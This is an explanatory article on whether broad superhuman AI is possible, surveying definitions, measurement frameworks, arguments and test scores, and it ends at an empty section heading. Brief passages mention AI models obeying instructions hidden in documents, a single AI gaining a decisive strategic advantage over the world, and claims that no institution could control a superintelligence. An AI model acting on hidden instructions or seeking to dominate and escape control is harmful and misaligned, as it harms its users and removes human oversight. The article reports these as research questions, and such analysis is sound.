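# Broad superhuman AI: whether it will arrive, and what changes if there are several such systems

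## What broad superhuman capability means

Broad superhuman artificial intelligence would be a machine, or a group of machines working together, that does better than people at nearly every kind of mental work, from science and law to management and learning a new trade. Researchers usually call it superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nobody has built it. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach the nearer goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade. AGI is an AI roughly as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. That ambition has given two old questions some urgency: whether AI will go on to surpass people across the whole range of their abilities, and whether a world with several such systems would differ from a world that one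 of them dominates. Both questions depend on words ("range", "system") that researchers use in different ways.

### Superhuman at one thing

Machines have outperformed the best people at single tasks for decades. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the strongest professional players of the board game Go in 2016. The same company's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, work that could take a laboratory months or years per protein. Their performance is superhuman but narrow, because each system does better than the best people in only one field. Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo and AlphaFold as superintelligence for that reason.

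A longer list of skills would not by itself make a system general. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. People apply what they know to unfamiliar tasks, so many definitions of generality include the ability to learn.

Present-day language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, fit neither description well. They are not narrow, since they can write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs, but they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already surpass people in many respects but are not general enough. If so, a system will qualify for a broad label only when its weakest abilities reach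 the required level, long after its strongest have done so.

### Ways of measuring breadth

The best-known attempt to organize the vocabulary is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position*, 2023). The researchers reviewed nine earlier definitions, including Alan Turing's imitation game and OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". They found that many definitions didn't specify which tasks and which people the comparison covered. They proposed a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other.

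Performance on the grid is relative to adults who have the skill in question, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "Expert" at the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists two levels above these, "Virtuoso" at the 99th percentile and "Superhuman" for performance better than every human. Morris and colleagues have since renamed "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". On the generality axis, a system is either narrow, meaning it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The grid classes AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso system, one level below Superhuman, although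 Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman.

A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. Later models have exceeded that level in mathematics. Because the rating depends only on most tasks, a "Superhuman" general system could still do worse than ordinary people on a minority of them. The grid does not include a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous ratings would need a standard benchmark, which they leave for others to build.

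Sixteen years earlier Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid picking tasks at all. They took in every task that a computer could simulate and added up an agent's performance over the lot. Their measure, now usually called the Legg-Hutter score, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The terms mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that takes the history of what has happened so far and picks the next action. A person pressing buttons qualifies.
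- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A simple one tosses two coins each round and pays the agent for guessing the number of heads. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
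- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

Some uneven weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all get equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as part of intelligence. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

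This weighting separates narrow from broad ability. Deep Blue collects a lot of reward in the chess environment, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it is outscored by a very crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI, at the other end of the scale, is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Genewein and colleagues use it as the far end of a continuum, with human-level AI and superintelligence somewhere below it.

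This score is elegant and gives "more general" an exact meaning, but it is close to useless for rating an actual system. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost entirely on those below. Legg and Hutter could not say how well a person would do, and wondered whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses.

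Two recent frameworks borrow from psychologists, who have spent a century measuring how people's abilities compare. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human cognition that psychologists built by analysing which test results rise and fall together. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Testing them separately makes it harder for a system to cover a gap with a workaround. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories.

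Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also name ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, but their list differs. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and it leaves out speed, which they would measure alongside the faculties. They propose to give a broad set of unpublished tasks to an AI and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plot the AI's percentile on each faculty. They don't combine the percentiles into a total score, and they consider a system below the human median on even one faculty to have a significant weakness, however well it does on the others.

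Neither measure extends far beyond human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score of 100% as AGI, and say they are measuring what educated individuals can commonly do, not their combined expertise. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as able to match almost anyone in the sample, but add that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The comparison group also matters. For translating Japanese contracts, the median skilled translator, which Morris and colleagues would use, is a much higher bar than the median adult with a secondary education.

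### How high to set the bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They compare AI with groups rather than individuals because a single AI may itself run as millions of instances. In their example, tens of thousands of experts work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The AI must reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that would mean beating 200,000 person-years of work in about one year.

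Fixing the date at 2010 keeps the bar from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, in the extreme case, the experts could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter bar, "human obsolescence", which a system meets when adding a large group of people no longer improves the results. They set it aside, partly because people would still have to decide which results are worth having.

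The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, mostly avoids the term AGI and uses testable milestones instead. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can automate all AI research and development, so that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. More precisely, the SAR must match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one at judging which experiments to run and what to learn from them. It must do this with 1% of the company's computing power, and must also be able to take over all the coding with 5%.

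A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The test is again a thought experiment, in which the system arrives in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. To pass, it must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It need not automate them all at once, but half of US AI computing power must be enough to automate any tenth of them.

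The AI Futures Project counts an AI as superintelligent if it exceeds the best human by twice as many standard deviations as the best human exceeds the median professional. If the best lawyer is four standard deviations above the median lawyer, the AI must be eight above the best lawyer. No human population contains anyone that far above the median, so the definition relies on imagined samples from parallel Earths.

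SAR covers only the work of making better AI, so it is closer in scope to AlphaGo than to superintelligence. TED-AI is broad, but its standard is the best individual in each field. Genewein and colleagues remark that a system at expert level in everything would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since it would lie between their AGI and their ASI, and no human is an expert in everything. Their bar for ASI is higher because a research field can do things that its best member cannot.

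To see the differences, suppose an AI system writes software and plans AI experiments better than anyone alive, at modest cost. It does nearly all other text-based work about as well as the median practitioner, but it interprets images and audio poorly.

| Bar | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Pass | It beats the best people at coding and at judging experiments. |
| Competent AGI on the Google DeepMind grid | Probably a pass | Weak sight and hearing do not lower the rating if most cognitive tasks need neither. |
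| AGI score of 100% | Fail | Vision and hearing carry 20 of the 100 points, and parts of working memory depend on them too. |
| TED-AI | Fail | Median work in law or finance falls short of the top experts. |
| ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it | Fail | In most fields it would not beat one good expert, let alone thousands. |

A system that made the world's best AI researchers redundant would thus fall short of AGI on the psychological definition.

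### Who chooses the tasks

Results like these add to a long-standing objection that whoever picks the tasks decides the verdict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested this objection on the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. With evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the Google DeepMind grid, the psychological approach and AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without data on whether workers were being replaced. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

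According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet objects that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data a developer can produce skill without producing any general ability to reason. Adding tasks to a benchmark does not help if the developer can train on all of them. Burnell and colleagues try to address this by keeping their test items private.

The objection can be proved for the Legg-Hutter score, which was meant to escape human preferences. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the ranking depends on the reference computer used to define "simple". For any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish, one can design a reference computer on which a very short program describes a world that runs normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. That world then carries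 most of the weight in the score, so the foolish rule scores almost as high as possible. A similar choice makes AIXI, the supposed ideal agent, score close to the minimum. These reference computers are contrived, and Legg and Hutter may well be right that switching between simple ones would matter little for highly intelligent machines. But nobody has found a principled way to say which computer is the natural one, so mathematics alone does not supply a neutral list of tasks.

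Aguilera Briones notes that declaring AGI can move company valuations and set off regulation, and that the companies building the systems circulate definitions that suit their own plans. This doesn't make those definitions false, but it does make them less independent. The literature on generality also comes from a small community. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is an author of the 2007 score, the 2023 grid, the 2026 cognitive framework and *From AGI to ASI*.

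The usual reply is that the exact threshold matters little. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and say that a rough description is enough, as long as AGI and ASI are far apart on it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time. The hypothetical researcher with poor eyesight supports this view, since such a system would change the pace of AI development whatever anyone called it.

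The reply works for questions about effects, but less well for contracts and laws that use "AGI" as a trigger, and for forecasts. A forecast date for "AGI" means little unless the forecaster says which threshold it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the term is used for economic task completion, for TED-AI and for the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which two wordings produced median dates almost seventy years apart.

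### One system or several

Much of the vocabulary for describing how many systems there are comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton. The agency could be an AI, a government, or a firm alliance of states, so long as no rival can overrule it.

In a multipolar world, several powerful AI systems, or their owners, coexist and none dominates. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, defines such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The term covers both a stable balance between cautious rivals and unrestrained competition.

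A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. The holder could use that lead to create a singleton, but might choose not to. States could also create a singleton by treaty without any of them having such a lead.

"Several systems" is ambiguous because it can mean several models, several running copies or several owners. A model is the set of numbers that training produces. A copy, or instance, is one run of that model on a computer. An operator can start as many copies as the hardware allows and can give them all the same memories. An owner is the company, state or person who controls what the copies do. If one company runs a million copies of one model, there are a million agents at work but only one model and one owner. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and rival states adopt it, there is still one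 model, but it has many owners with opposed aims. If a single company has five different models, there are several models but one owner.

Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as a single superintelligence. They can imagine a future with one or more "super-collectives", each made of near-identical agents that share what they learn almost instantly, or one with very diverse specialists that organise themselves through something like a market. Both futures contain huge numbers of copies, but they differ in how many independent decision-makers there are, which can't be determined by counting copies.

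It is also becoming harder to say where a single system begins and ends. Burnell and colleagues observe that modern AI products combine a model with instructions, tools and sometimes calls to other AI systems. They recommend testing the whole combination because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. The number of models can also change after release. An owner who retrains some copies on private data creates a second model, which may behave differently from the copies that others still run.

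## Arguments for and against its possibility

The case that a superintelligence could exist starts from reasoning about minds and machines. It has four premises.

1. Thinking is a physical process that machines can carry out.
2. Nothing marks human ability as the highest level such a process can reach.
3. Digital minds have advantages over biological ones, and these advantages grow with computing power.
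4. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build such minds.

If the first three are true, a machine that outdoes people at nearly all mental work can exist. The fourth concerns whether anyone will build it.

### Thinking as a physical process

As far as anyone can tell, the brain obeys the same physical laws as everything else, so at least one arrangement of matter can think. The usual argument that a digital computer could do the same work relies on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a device that follows a finite list of rules and writes symbols on an endless tape. An ordinary computer can do anything a Turing machine can, given enough memory and time. Most researchers also assume that a Turing machine could simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. The brain's activity is such a process, so a computer could in principle simulate a brain and arrive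 at the same answers.

Genewein and colleagues describe that assumption as widely accepted, though some dispute it. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics, which might be impossible for any computer to simulate. If the brain's problem-solving depended on such physics, the assumption would be false for digital computers. But a machine doesn't have to copy the brain, or be conscious, to solve the same problems. Deep Blue, for example, played chess by examining millions of positions a second, which no grandmaster does.

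The argument doesn't establish how many resources this would take. A cell-by-cell simulation of a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever own. The human brain gives some reason for optimism, since evolution produced it without a plan and it runs on about 20 watts, but neither fact explains how to build an equivalent.

### Why people would not be the ceiling

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists the physical constraints on human thought: the brain's cell count, energy supply, signalling speed, memory, the reliability of its parts and the rate at which information gets in and out. These are limits of the brain rather than of intelligence in general, and a data centre has different ones. Carlsmith adds that cognitive ability varies among people and between species, and that machines already match or exceed people at tasks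 such as calculation and games.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the speed of computers and brains. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural signal, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The figure of a thousand is only an illustration. The calculation also covers only speed, and a system that can't do algebra still couldn't do it if it ran faster.

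A general ceiling at the human level is unlikely, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit of what is possible. But this argument doesn't show how much room there is above the human level, or whether every task leaves room for improvement. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay that questions how far a superintelligence could outperform people, points out that writers often simply assume "ample headroom" across virtually all domains.

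### What a digital mind gains without becoming cleverer

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence. A hypothetical AI whose legal skill stays fixed at the median lawyer's level illustrates what each advantage adds.

An AI with the ability of a median lawyer would read and write faster than one, since present language models can take in several books in seconds. It could also think faster, because its owner can add hardware that speeds up each step or runs many lines of reasoning in parallel. At fifty times human pace, it would finish a year's thinking in about a week. It would also have a better memory. It could keep an entire case file in view while drafting a letter, and it could memorise much of the published law, as current models have memorised large parts of the internet. These three advantages would remove many errors of haste and forgetting, but they wouldn't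 necessarily produce an argument that no median lawyer would think of.

The AI lawyer also wouldn't be tied to particular hardware. Unlike a person, who can't move to a better brain, it could move to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, perhaps even while working, or run on several machines at once. Training a human lawyer takes years and yields one lawyer, but the AI's owner could start ten thousand copies with the same knowledge and memories, pause most of them when business is slow, and restore any of them from a backup.

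The copies could then share experience. If ten thousand copies each handled one dispute, every copy could learn from all ten thousand. Identical copies could also average their learning signals, the small corrections that training makes to a model's internal numbers, so that each changes as though it had done all the work. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of another agent's actions may leave out what caused them, so a system that learns to act from such records can learn the wrong lesson.

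Copying and sharing make the largest difference, because they turn one ordinary lawyer into a very large and well-informed firm. Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. This is convincing for work that divides into parts, but less so for work that needs one unusual idea, since ten thousand copies of a lawyer have the same blind spots. Experiments on collectives are needed to find out how much a group can add to its members' abilities.

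Digital hardware also has drawbacks. Analogue computation, which the brain uses in part, could be more energy-efficient. According to Genewein and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from communicating slowly, because it forces them to build compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. A machine with fast connections may never need such models and so may never form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

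### The incentive to build one

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) attributes the race for superhuman AI to a belief that intelligence is power. Each company or state expects to use that power well and fears that a rival will get it first. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Genewein and colleagues describe a selection effect that puts pressure even on reluctant competitors. States that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence, whether or not the technology improves human welfare.

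This is the only one of the four premises that people can change. *Keep the Future Human* argues that they should, and that the competitors misjudge their own interests because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence once it existed.

### The theoretical maximum

We can also ask mathematically whether human ability is a ceiling. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in. After each observation, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the observation well, and it plans ahead using all of them together. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because actions that provide useful information raise its expected future reward.

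No agent can get a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent. AIXI's prediction method also makes the fewest mistakes on average, so it sets a limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of experience. Even AIXI makes mistakes until it has seen enough evidence. The theory therefore contains no barrier at the human level, but it doesn't support the idea of an all-knowing machine.

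The theory of AIXI is much less informative about machines that someone could build. Programs can only approximate AIXI, and although they improve with more computing power, the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. AIXI is also not computable, so it can't include itself, or another AIXI, among the things it reasons about. A 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues addresses this. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's optimality also depends on the choice of reference computer. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself to design a modern engine.

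They do see a link between AIXI and current practice, in that training a huge model to predict text is a crude but feasible version of AIXI's predicting half, and adding search and planning resembles the other half. They think this suggests that the present approach could produce much more capable systems, perhaps even superintelligence, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

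### Four routes and what could block them

The possibility argument is more persuasive if there is some way to get from here to there. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- scaling, which means more computing power, bigger models and more data;
- new paradigms, or different ways of building and training AI;
- collectives, in which many agents together achieve what none could alone;
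- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research.

Developers could follow all four at once. Genewein and colleagues also identify seven frictions that could hinder progress: too little data, demands for money and natural resources that grow too fast, inadequate neural networks, research that gets harder, an "abstraction barrier" to forming new concepts, the difficulty of evaluating systems more capable than their evaluators, and a deliberate slowdown. They leave open how severe each would be.

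Scaling has the longest record. Over the range tested, performance has usually improved predictably as models, data and computing power grew. But developers may run out of good human text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that this will happen later this decade. Models can write more, but naively training them on their own output stalls progress or makes them worse. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, suggests a remedy. A developer can let a model spend extra computing time improving its answers, then train the next model to give the improved answers straight away. If this works broadly, developers can use computing power to produce the missing data, and the shortage will slow progress without stopping it.

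The supply of chips, electricity and suitable sites limits computing power. Developers can keep paying for more only if AI earns enough, and Genewein and colleagues consider those returns hard to estimate. When a model runs on thousands of chips, moving data between them can also take longer than the calculations, so each additional chip contributes less. More efficient algorithms offset part of the cost by getting more out of the same hardware.

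New paradigms matter if scaling the standard method isn't enough. Developers now train a large neural network to predict human-made data, refine it, and then freeze its internal numbers, so the finished model doesn't keep learning from use. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this method isn't enough even for AGI. Researchers are trying to add continual learning, longer memory and more reliable decision-making. According to Fortune (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Both men are working on other routes to it.

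Some faults in current models may be hard to fix by adding components. Models confidently state falsehoods, partly because their training text isn't labeled with how certain each statement is. They also follow instructions that attackers hide in documents, which may be unavoidable in a good text predictor. These faults have become less severe with each generation, so gradual improvement may be enough. If it isn't, someone will have to invent a different kind of model, and no one can predict when that will happen. Advances also take more effort as a field matures. Keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI systems that do research could be copied to supply that effort, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

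The abstraction barrier is the most philosophical of the frictions. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the Google DeepMind report, argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an agent that has experiences and can connect symbols to physical reality. The report gives the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. It suggests that this model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation.

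That thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because no single person went from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. It took generations of scientists who ran experiments and built on each other's results. Hassabis has proposed a fairer test, in which an AI must produce general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said that no system could do it. AI has since proved important new theorems, but a theorem can be new without requiring a new conceptual framework. If the barrier is real, a superintelligence may have to learn from sensors and experiments, and its progress would then depend partly on how long those experiments take.

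### Whether any intelligence is general

LeCun also objects to the idea of general intelligence itself. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI a misnomer. He told an audience at Columbia Engineering that people feel that their intelligence is general because the only problems they can imagine are those within their reach. A related objection is that intelligence has no single scale. If one mind can be better than another in some respects and worse in others, "smarter than people" may have no definite meaning.

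Hassabis replied on X, in posts quoted by The Decoder, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted one constraint from the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over every conceivable problem, no learning method beats any other, so a finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it will meet. But he calls a system general if its design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines that come close to this.

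According to Webull, LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words. He conceded that the brain is a universal computer in theory, but said that under realistic constraints it is very inefficient at most computational problems. Both claims can be true, because a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any computation, but would need more than a lifetime for most of those a phone does in a second.

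LeCun's point undermines loose talk of "human-level" intelligence, but it does little to rule out machines that surpass people. If human minds are specialised, broader ones could exist. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) reaches this conclusion, arguing that an individual can master only a few fields and can't transfer that mastery to someone else, whereas a machine could in theory combine the abilities of many people. Such a machine would on average outperform any individual across all fields, though perhaps not humanity working together.

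The argument that superhuman AI is possible does not depend on measuring intelligence on a single scale. A system that did better than people on each of a hundred separate scales would be superintelligent under any definition, even if nobody could combine its scores into one. The practical difficulty is that one system has to be good at everything at once, and specialising in some tasks can make it worse at others. A group of specialised models could avoid this problem, as human institutions do.

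### Tasks with low ceilings

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a different case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to remain a tool under human control and to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that trained people may already be close to the best possible performance on some important tasks. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Prospect reports a similar expectation about predicting rare surprises such as revolutions.

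The forecasting example rests on a sound principle. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence's observation that uncertainty grows quickly as forecasts extend further ahead, and that beyond some point more computing power doesn't help. Suppose that errors in measuring a system double every day. Making the measurements twice as accurate then extends a useful forecast by one day, and extending it by ten days requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate. A more intelligent forecaster using the same instruments would soon reach the same limit.

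Some tasks have a ceiling that no mind can exceed. No superintelligence will beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, for example. The question for broad superhuman AI is how many important tasks have such a ceiling and how close experts are to it. The AI Futures Project has replied, in one reader's paraphrase, that in every field people take some genius for the limit of human potential until a greater one comes along. This is a fair warning about fields such as mathematics or chess, where ability has kept rising, but it proves little about predicting elections, where part of the outcome may depend on facts that nobody can observe in advance.

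Theory can't settle the matter either. Known limits on computation rule out provably perfect chess, yet programs play far better than any person by using good approximations. Genewein and colleagues point out that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to try. Even if performance on some tasks has a low ceiling, AI would keep its digital advantages. An AI that only equalled the best forecasters could answer a million questions while they answered one. So the objection, if correct, would shorten the list of tasks at which superintelligence beats people, but the definitions require superiority only at "virtually all" tasks, which allows for some ties.

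### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what it can change in the world. Power depends on money, permission, access to equipment and the cooperation of institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The three researchers want faster trials, and they don't think a more capable AI would make that reform unnecessary. Axios similarly argues that companies and governments would have to redesign their work before even a very rapid laboratory advance changed daily life.

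This is a good argument against assuming that superintelligence would transform society at once, but it doesn't show that superintelligence can't exist. A system could surpass every human expert before regulators had approved it for any use. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

The two Princeton researchers have since clarified and qualified their thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues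 expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their remaining doubts about AI itself concern open-ended work whose results nobody can easily check, and they have begun to test these doubts by giving AI agents research projects. "AI as Normal Technology" is therefore mainly a theory of how slowly society absorbs AI, with a stated exception for the kind of discontinuity that many advocates of superintelligence expect.

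### Accelerating growth and the question of when

Many accounts of superintelligence rely on recursive improvement that keeps accelerating. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this idea, and Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption. They add that frictions in finite natural systems usually slow growth long before it becomes extreme, producing an S-shaped curve. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply rapidly until they run out of food.

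None of the four premises involves accelerating growth, so the objection doesn't weaken the case for possibility. Steady progress would also lead to superintelligence, only later, and progress that follows an S-curve can level off far above the human level as well as below it. Thorstad's criticism does weaken the common argument that superintelligence will arrive soon after AI starts helping with AI research. To draw that conclusion, we would need to know how much AI speeds up research and when frictions start to slow it down, and Genewein and colleagues say that the timing of the frictions is unknown.

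In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates claims about imminent superintelligence into a view about the direction of AI and a view about its speed and scale. The arguments from physics, the brain's constraints and the advantages of digital hardware are good evidence about direction, because they make it hard to maintain that machines could never surpass people across most cognitive work. They would have been nearly as strong in 1990, when no such machine was in prospect, so they can't establish when one might arrive.

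The predicted arrival date of superintelligence depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If superintelligence needed a thousandfold improvement in some measurable quantity, it would be three years away at tenfold growth a year and ten years away at twofold growth. Acceleration widens the gap further. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

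## What tests show about the breadth of present systems

Nearly all tests of present systems find that the same system is far above people on some tasks and below them on others, a pattern called a jagged profile. Researchers disagree about whether current training methods will improve the weak abilities or whether they need something those methods don't supply.

### Ten abilities in two models

The AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed combines many small tests. It covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and divides each ability into narrower parts worth a few points apiece. General knowledge has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Many of the questions are easy for an adult, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. There is no fixed set of questions, so anyone can give a model suitable tasks and judge the answers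 by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
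| Hearing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. Three abilities did not improve. To earn points for storing memories, a system would have to, for example, recall the gist of a story it encountered earlier or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder.

The test's mathematics section stops at calculus, so a model that proves new theorems can't score higher on that section than GPT-5. The test therefore can't measure most of what happened in mathematics in 2026, although a model that began to form lasting memories would get a higher overall score.

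Google DeepMind's cognitive framework would compare systems more directly with a sample of people, and an independent third party would check the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want every score to include a margin of uncertainty, partly because an AI's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task.

So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues published describe three hypothetical systems. They found useful existing tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning. They are now working with academics to fill these gaps. Learning, a likely weak spot of current models, is therefore also one of the faculties with the fewest good tests.

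### High points and low points

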